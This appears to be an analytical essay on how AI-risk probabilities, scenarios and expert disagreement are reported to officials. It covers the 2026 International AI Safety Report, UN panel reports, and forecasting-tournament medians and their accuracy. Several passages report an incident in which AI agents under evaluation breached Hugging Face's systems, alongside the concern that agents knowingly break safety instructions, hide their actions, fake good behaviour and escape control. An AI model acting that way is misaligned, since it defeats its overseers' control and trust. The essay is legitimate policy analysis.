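The International AI Safety Report 2026 does include some probabilities. Its chapter on what AI may be able to do by 2030 discusses whether AI could speed up AI research, and cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

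This is a good way to report a disagreement briefly, because readers learn what the question was, who answered it and how far apart the two groups were. But it leaves out how many people took part and how widely the answers varied within each group, and "the next few years" is vague.

The forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the condition that AI systems could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. This presumably refers to the superforecasters, since the AI experts had started at 20%. The increase suggests that much of the gap between the groups comes from different expectations about what AI systems will soon be able to do. Outperforming researchers on month-long projects therefore looks like a crux of the disagreement, and officials can watch for it.

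Forecasts like these are also valuable because they can be proved wrong, whereas nobody could check the word "modest" against later results. The 2026 edition reports a forecast for undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics test. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Five months after the edition came out, the UN panel reported a top FrontierMath score of 88%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the experts were clearly too cautious.

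### Four futures without odds

The same chapter has four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries.

- If progress stalls, AI systems can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of human support.
- If progress slows, they are useful assistants that can handle longer tasks but struggle to learn new skills.
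- If progress continues, they work like expert collaborators and can complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month.
- If progress accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and can pursue broad goals on their own.

The OECD described how each scenario might come about. It compared the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed until about 1960 and then levelled off, and the acceleration to the progress of DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020.

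Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but assign them no probabilities, and they report little expert consensus on which is most likely. This does not mean that the scenarios are equally likely, and the same is true of the British government's five scenarios from 2023. Evidence has already begun to make some of the four look more likely than others. The scenario in which progress stalls requires gains to hit fundamental limits some time after 2025, and the mathematics scores from 2026 show no sign of that.

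The OECD's scenarios cover a wider range than the British ones, which deliberately left out largely benign futures. But all four OECD scenarios are about capabilities, and none describes a loss of control. The 2025 edition at least linked capabilities to loss of control, by calling dangerous capabilities unlikely unless progress was extremely rapid. A similar sentence under each of the 2026 scenarios would have shown officials how much the risk depends on which scenario occurs.

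### Why loss of control gets no figure

According to the 2026 edition, governments started the project so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the new forecasts and scenarios would help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. So it is reasonable to ask why the team gave a likelihood for faster AI research but not for loss of control.

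Disagreement among experts cannot fully explain the lack of a numerical estimate of risk. Two groups of forecasters differed by a factor of 2.5 on the pace of progress, and both medians were still published.

A shortage of numbers is not a full explanation either. By the time the team finished the 2026 edition, Grace and colleagues had surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had been published. But the survey and the tournament both concern extinction or comparable disasters, and loss of control need not kill anyone. To use these figures, the writers would have had to explain the difference at length, and many readers would have remembered only the number.

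The question itself is a bigger obstacle. Researchers can check whether AI models have reached a certain score on a test, but they have no agreed way of telling when regaining control of an AI system has become "extremely costly". Experts also disagree about which abilities a system would need to escape control, and the 2026 report acknowledges that researchers lack detailed accounts of how a loss of control would unfold. The 2024 report made the more general point that expert opinion can offer some guidance where research is thin, but cannot replace it.

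These are good reasons for not endorsing a single figure, but weaker reasons for not asking experts for their estimates. The team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, and it could have asked the same kinds of people about loss of control, using its own definition and a fixed date. Even if the answers had been poor estimates of the risk, they would have shown whether the "implausible" group was most of the experts or a handful.

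### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. At least four other members have worked on the International AI Safety Report as writers, advisers or national nominees. The two bodies are therefore not fully independent of each other.

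In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements", without recommending policies. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

The UN panel's executive summary describes little of the disagreement among experts about the risk of losing control of AI. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. It did not mention that some experts find such outcomes implausible.

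The summary has no scale of confidence either. It states present facts flatly and uses "may" or "could" for the future. Readers have to guess what probability "may" implies, and the same word is used for both catastrophe and the more ordinary prospect that AI agents will bring economic benefits. The statement that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow their instructions is true whether violations are common or extremely rare, although the panel added that cases of violation are accumulating.

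The panel handled conflicting evidence better when writing about jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel reported both results and suggested that different institutions produce different outcomes. That explanation may be wrong, but readers can see which results conflict.

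The staff-written web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives a stronger warning than the report's executive summary. The page's "central warning" is that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities. The executive summary also presents the gap between capabilities and safeguards as a fact, but it qualifies the consequences with "may". An official who sees only the web page gets a simpler and more confident message.

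The UN panel also changed the meaning of "evidence dilemma." The International AI Safety Report uses the phrase to cover the downsides of both acting too early and waiting. In the UN version, policymakers need evidence but may get it too late. This version omits the downsides of acting early, so it reads more like an argument for acting quickly.

### "Broad, but not unilateral"

In its disclaimer, the panel describes the report as a broad consensus and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members then affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" means done by one side alone, so the panel almost certainly meant "unanimous". The error is unfortunate because the panel uses this sentence to tell governments how far its 40 experts agree.

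Even with the right word, the disclaimer is of little use to an official because it applies to the whole document, from school lessons to loss of control. Every member may have accepted the passage on control and objected to something about copyright, or a third of them may have thought the passage on control alarmist. The panel could have attached the disclaimer to particular findings or named the topics on which members differed. The interim International AI Safety Report was more open, since readers could see that the Irish nominee had objected and why.

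The panel defined a "balanced" analysis as one that weighs the data without undue optimism or pessimism. This is a good definition because it does not require giving every opinion equal space. But to judge whether the panel's analysis met it, readers would need to know what the dissenting members thought the panel got wrong.

### The September brief on losing control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026 as an advance unedited version. The brief concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the summary on its web page for the brief, the panel states that it gives no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control.

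The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is worded more carefully than most attempts at this problem. The panel does not forecast a severe loss of human control, but it also refuses to treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. This keeps officials from making the common mistakes of quoting the panel as forecasting a disaster or taking the absence of a forecast as reassurance.

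It still gives them no sense of how large the risk is, since an expert who puts it at 1% and one who puts it at 60% could both sign that sentence. Neither the press release nor the web summary gives a level of confidence for the panel's findings or mentions a dissenting member.

The press release contains two readings of the incident. The panel's "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind. The more serious concern is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security practice would address the first problem but might not be enough for the second. The panel did not say whether its members were divided between the two readings.

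Bengio was more pointed in the press release. He said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) and that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". In February, the International AI Safety Report had traced the experts' disagreement to the same three factors. For most of the relevant behaviour, the report could then cite only rudimentary versions, mainly from laboratory tests.

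The incident should therefore have changed some minds, particularly among people who doubted that AI systems would act against their instructions outside a laboratory. Its implications are less clear for sceptics who trust monitoring to catch such behaviour in time. They can point out that people did stop the agents. The panel correctly answers that stopping this incident does not assure control over more capable systems, but one successful intervention is not evidence of failure either.

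The panel also used a broader definition of loss of control than the International AI Safety Report. The brief defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Unlike the report, the brief does not require that control be impossible or extremely costly to regain. A system that escapes supervision for a weekend could meet the panel's definition and fall far short of the report's, so an expert could reasonably call loss of control likely under the first and implausible under the second.

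## The gap between superforecasters and AI experts

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel gives officials a probability of catastrophe. The most thorough attempt to get one from experts is still the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, gave superforecasters and AI experts the same questions and definitions and paid them to argue. After four months, the median AI expert still thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

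### How the tournament worked

Before the tournament, anyone writing a briefing had to rely on scattered guesses. When Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, looked for earlier estimates, he found a table of personal estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, a survey that people at a conference had filled in quickly, and a few policy reports (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). These sources defined an AI catastrophe as anything from AI having a bad effect to AI killing everyone.

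The 89 superforecasters came from earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had scored people's forecasts for a year or two on questions such as who would win a foreign election. To find experts, the organisers contacted research groups, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members treat extinction risk as a priority. Applicants had to answer questions about their views on existential risk when they signed up. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and 80 got places after analysts screened their publications and work histories.

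Only 32 of those 80 were AI experts. Another 15 studied long-run risks in general, 12 specialised in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. So the "AI experts" in the results are about 30 people, a small group for a number that governments might quote. (Copying from secondary accounts is risky here. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, has the totals for superforecasters and experts the wrong way round.)

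Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. Next, they merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at what other teams had said and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

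It is hard to pay people for accuracy when nobody will know the answer until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already pointed out that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted other people's answers most accurately got the highest scores, and the institute paid bonuses to people who did this well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

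Under this scheme, participants could hold an unusual view without losing money, as long as they knew it was unusual. They weren't paid for being right about 2100, so their incentive to think hard about their own estimates was indirect.

Karger said the team spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as a 10% death toll, and extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing the world's population below 5,000.

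### What the two groups answered

Hadshar gives these medians for the AI questions, with the number of people who answered.

| Outcome caused by AI | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

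The size of the gap depends on the date and the measure. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', and for 2100 it is 8 times. The difference in percentage points instead grows, from almost zero for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. A writer could truthfully describe the disagreement as enormous or as less than three percentage points.

People often quote the wrong figures for the risk of extinction from AI. The headline results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 6% according to experts and 1% according to superforecasters, are for extinction from any cause. Even Karger, who gave the correct AI figures at one point in his interview, later remembered them as 6% and 1%. The "roughly 3%" that Saeri and colleagues cite for extinction from AI matches the median of the 29 AI experts but leaves out 88 superforecasters, whose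 median was an eighth as high.

The medians also don't show most of the disagreement. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that some superforecasters answered exactly zero. The AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between about 0.1% and near certainty, apart from two that were much lower. Half of the superforecasters answered 0.38% or more, which is within the range of nearly all the experts. It would therefore be wrong to tell a minister that superforecasters dismiss the risk and AI experts fear it.

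A confidence interval around the median can further hide disagreement within a group. For extinction from all causes, the upper end of the interval around the superforecasters' median was only twice the lower end. The interval measures how precisely the organisers had estimated the median, not how far apart the members were, so a reader who takes it for the range of opinion will think the superforecasters nearly agreed.

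Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format for how few minds had changed. They had argued in written comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one remembered waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by then. Others complained elsewhere about careless answers, such as a higher probability for 2030 than for 2050. Better discussion might have helped, but probably not much. In a smaller project in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a concerned group at 20% and a sceptical group at 0.12%. They barely converged either, even after what Karger estimated was 50 to 100 hours of work each.

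Superforecasters and AI experts agreed more about priorities. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked in the survey after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. For a minister deciding whether to fund more research on AI risk, the groups' agreement about priorities may be more useful than either group's median.

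### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, close to the experts' 3%. Readers might see this as public support for the experts.

In a follow-up survey, the institute changed how it asked the question. It showed people from the same sample ten reference probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from all causes fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000.

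The institute had changed both the odds format and the list of examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The format could matter because people mostly see percentages in contexts like elections, where the numbers are large, and odds in contexts like lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" may write 2% in one format and 1 in several million in the other. The examples could matter too, since the second answer is suspiciously close to the reference probabilities and so isn't necessarily the person's true opinion.

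An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the organisers tested neither group this way. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an answer by a factor of 600, far more than the eightfold gap between the medians.

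Participants may also have anchored on earlier estimates. The background material on AI risk listed seven, of which four were exactly 5% and only one was clearly below 1%. Superforecasters saw the same list, so the list cannot explain the gap unless it influenced experts more.

### Why the groups might differ

People who worry about AI risk may be more likely to become experts on it and to join a tournament about it. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual too. One reader of the announcement suggested that people who volunteer for months of argument about the end of the world are more open than most to strange ideas, but neither the reader nor the institute has tested this.

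The results for other risks only partly support the selection explanation. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so some of the disagreement may come from a general sense of how fragile the world is. But both groups put the probability of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes by 2100 at about 0.004%. If the experts had simply been pessimistic, their estimate should have been higher than the superforecasters'.

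Nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%, a sevenfold gap similar to the one for AI. Each field may attract people who fear its subject, or people who study a subject for years may learn about dangers that generalists miss. The tournament's results are consistent with both explanations.

The agreement about asteroids suggests another explanation, which is that the groups reason differently when they have no historical record to use. Scientists know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups could start from the same base rate. AI has no such base rate. Arguments for a low number relied on general patterns, such as the poor record of people who predict advanced AI and the practical difficulty of killing everyone. Arguments for a high number relied more on specific mechanisms, such as an AI system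 that designs a pathogen or improves itself until people cannot stop it.

The superforecasters and the experts seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The superforecasters' median for extinction is 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25% of theirs. Dividing medians is crude, but the ratios suggest that the two groups had fairly similar views on how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. So the difficulty of killing everyone probably explains little of the gap, though much of the sceptical argument was about it. One team noted, for example, that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes alone may number around ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction.

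The two groups disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive. The median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. They disagreed much more about its effects, with AI experts giving a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100 and superforecasters giving 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this difference is a key reason for the gap on risk, because superforecasters expected society to absorb new capabilities gradually and under regulation.

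A survey after the tournament somewhat supports this view. Its organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and then estimate the chance of extinction by 2100.

| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same people's tournament answers) | 0.225% | 2% | About 9 |
| Artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
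| World output jumps by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Assuming the arrival of advanced AI closed about a third of the gap between the groups, though it should have closed most of it if they differed only about when advanced AI would arrive. Assuming an economic jump closed more, which fits Karger's view that the groups mainly disagree about AI's effects. But only 23 experts answered the conditional questions, and they oddly gave a lower risk for the economic jump than for artificial general intelligence, so the difference may be noise. The survey also asked simply about "human extinction", without the threshold of 5,000 people.

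An official who is convinced that artificial general intelligence will arrive well before 2070 should use the table's 1% as the superforecasters' estimate, rather than 0.38%. Even 1% may be too low if the technology arrives very soon, because the question covered every arrival date up to 2070.

Superforecasters may also be better at estimating probabilities, in which case officials should lean towards their answer. Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's answers, gives some evidence for this. In both groups, the top-scoring fifth were less worried. The top 16 superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The top five AI experts had a median of 0.24%, which is below the median for all superforecasters.

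Hadshar reports some evidence that people who score well on this measure also forecast short-run events well. But five experts are very few, and the superforecasters may have scored highly because they were familiar with one another's views. They were no better than experts at predicting what experts would say. Their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

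The superforecasters' record covers only questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has shown that the same skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute could at least check the near-term forecasts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The institute's summary of the findings, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

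| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

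Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by much more. The experts gave the four outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, but still put each below 50%. The same general improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

Experts did not have this advantage across all 38 questions, on which superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were nearly equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

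The experts may not have understood AI better than the superforecasters did. They seem to have expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The results don't rule out real insight into AI, but an official should be careful about concluding from the four AI questions that the experts were better forecasters.

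Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

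The institute had hoped to use the accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts to judge whose long-range forecasts were more credible. This did not work because the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Superforecasters did not forecast better than the experts in this tournament, so sceptics cannot cite greater accuracy here as a reason to trust them more on extinction. Nor can people who are worried about AI dismiss the superforecasters' 0.38% simply because they misjudged the mathematics tests. The questions may also have been poor at separating the two sides, because the participants most and least concerned about AI had given surprisingly similar answers about the near future. If both sides expect the same things by 2025, we cannot use the events of 2025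 to tell which side is right about 2100.

More questions will resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave a 9% chance.

### A panel that keeps asking

The tournament's participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 0.38% figure is therefore what superforecasters estimated before most people had used a chatbot.

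In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy answer questions roughly every month. Unlike a single tournament, the panel can show whether people change their minds as AI improves.

One of the institute's forecasts, apparently from this panel, was about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems' predictions with those that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

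All three dates now look too late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 17 entries rank above superforecasters on questions built from data sources such as Wikipedia. One AI system also ranks above them on questions from prediction markets, which more often require judgement about one-off events. The experts' FrontierMath forecast also proved too cautious.

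The superforecasters were the least wrong about ForecastBench, although in 2022 they had been further off than the experts on every AI test. They may have learned from that mistake, or they may know more about forecasting than about mathematics. It would be unfair to describe them in a briefing as people who always underestimate AI, and wrong to assume that they still think extinction from AI is as unlikely as they did in 2022.

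### What to state when reporting the gap

An official can describe the tournament's result fairly in a short paragraph, provided it includes the following.

- The exact question, which was whether AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. Without this, readers will confuse the AI figures with the 6% and 1% for all causes. The writer should also say that participants answered in percentages.
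- The date when answers closed, 31 October 2022.
- The number of people who answered this question, which was 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. The tournament's total of 169 makes the expert sample sound much larger than it was.
- How the organisers found them, including the advertising on blogs and the experts' much closer ties to effective altruism.
- Both medians, 0.38% and 3%, side by side.
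- The spread within each group, from zero upwards among superforecasters and from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty among most of the AI experts.
- The track record, meaning equal accuracy overall on 38 short-range questions, a clear lead for experts on the four AI results, and no link between accuracy and views on long-run risk.

The writer should not average the two groups' medians without giving a reason. Their midpoint is about 1.7%. Weighting them by group size gives about 1.0%, which is lower only because three times as many superforecasters as AI experts answered the question.

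## Whether officials should be given probabilities at all

It may be wrong to show a minister even a carefully labelled pair of medians. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should give such figures no weight. Narayanan knew what officials were reading because he had reviewed the British government's 2023 discussion paper.

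Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. If officials stop a company from releasing an AI model openly, they have to explain why, and a forecaster's word is not enough. A forecaster can support a probability with similar past cases, a tested theory or a good record on such questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI have none of these, which makes the numbers guesses. They object only to governments relying on these forecasts, not to researchers or companies making them.

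### No similar cases

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from data on a reference class of similar drivers. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder in politics. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have used failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions as the reference class. For extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

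Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class. One of her examples comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site she worked for, whose users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened. But countries have invaded one another many times, so this is weak evidence for forecasting without a reference class. Her other example, nuclear escalation, is more relevant. She cites James Acton, who compares forecasting it to predicting the 2024 US election using only results from before 1804. Acton still thinks the attempt worthwhile, mainly because it makes people ask what would raise the risk. This is a good reason to make a forecast, but it doesn't show that the resulting probability is reliable.

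The premise is weaker for loss of control than for extinction, because researchers can count smaller failures, such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face. But they have no reliable way to use the frequency of small failures to estimate the frequency of irreversible ones.

### No tested theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide.

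AI researchers have nothing comparable. Some estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it would need as much as the brain has. That assumption is shaky, and the result has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) offers a partial remedy by mapping the causal routes from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely each scenario is. This can show officials which step experts disagree about. But someone still has to guess the probability of each step, and the differences between guesses multiply. On a route with five steps, an expert who gives each step a 50% chance puts the probability of the harm at about 3%, while one who gives each step 80% puts it at about 33%.

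### No forecaster with a relevant record

The remaining basis for trusting a probability is the forecaster's record. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. To choose between the two groups, an official would have to know who is good at judging very unlikely events, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary forecasting scores barely measure this skill.

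A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event but never answered below 1% would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts each to be 95% sure of telling this forecaster apart from one who always gave the true probability, using the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, another standard measure, it would take about a trillion.

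These numbers are so large partly because the two people answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their logarithmic scores would differ only on the rare events, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question had a true probability below 1%. Researchers could detect this error in principle, but the tournament had only 172 questions, and skill at judging other rare events might not carry over to AI.

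Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of self-selection and partly because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers 0% for something that then happens. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions have to justify them. That requirement is fair, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

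### Whether officials can do without numbers

The premises mostly hold for extinction. The conclusion is more doubtful, because officials still have to decide whether to act or wait.

A commenter on the essay asked whether uncertainty could support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think these would probably increase existential risk. Hickman points out that this is also a claim about likelihood, and asks "by how much?" In the 2025 international report, Bengio and his team warned that if progress is extremely fast and AI systems often fake good behaviour, officials who wait for clear evidence may run out of time. They added that preparing has drawbacks too. An official who waits is therefore betting that the risk is small or distant, but a survey median isn't necessarily a better basis for that bet than the official's own judgement.

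People still think in probabilities when the numbers are left out. Hickman, who objects to vague words, complains that Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk "negligible". They wrote that good policies should help "even if the risk is negligible", so her misreading shows how easily words mislead. Elsewhere they are more precise. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. Khan's remark also supports their case for leaving numbers out, since it shows that the same number can alarm one person and reassure another.

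Numbers make mistakes easier to spot. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk after it together imply a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. The mistake would have been harder to notice if the sceptic had called the risk "negligible" and said an attack would make them "more worried".

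Another reply is that when knowledge is weak, the numbers should be less precise. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes interval probabilities, which give a range instead of a single value. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome. Its example is a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling one is 17%. Two sides definitely don't, so the "Plausibility" is 67%. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 33%, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but this would hide how much they don't know.

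An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% might have a Belief and a Plausibility of 25%, meaning they are sure of the odds. Or they might have a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, meaning they know almost nothing. Lohn wants officials to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He admits that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable. They also depend heavily on how analysts treat ignorance. If two experts have Beliefs of 15% and 20% in a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32% if the remainder represents ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if it represents belief that no catastrophe will happen.

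Officials may only need to know whether a risk exceeds some limit, and Hickman thinks what risk is unacceptable matters more than the exact spread of estimates. Using a limit helps if it lies outside the range where most estimates disagree. In the tournament, the median superforecaster's and median AI expert's estimates are both above 0.1%, but they fall on opposite sides of 1%. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises a similar problem for rules that protect AI systems once the probability that they are sentient passes a threshold, since someone still has to determine that probability.

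### How RAND handled AI in 2024

An assessment for the US government shows how hard it is to leave likelihood out. A 2022 law required federal officials to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, and they turned to a research centre run by RAND. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. (The second author is Anu Narayanan, not Arvind.)

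RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* gives two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. The first is that evidence on new or poorly understood risks is thin, and structured questioning of experts probably would not fix this. The second is that the six dangers it covers arise so differently that comparing them by probability would hide more than it revealed. The report still gives numbers where the evidence is good, such as one supereruption every 15,000 years or so and one globally devastating asteroid impact every 10 million. For AI, it calls the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and describes how AI could make other dangers worse and where people could intervene.

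But Willis and colleagues still made judgements of likelihood. They called the chance of AI disempowering humanity "unknowable" over a century, then wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years. They had warned in an earlier chapter that low confidence does not mean low probability, but a minister would probably still take "no compelling evidence" to mean "very unlikely". The two works they cited for the 30-year claim are about AI consciousness and whether language models gain abilities suddenly, not about losing control of AI.

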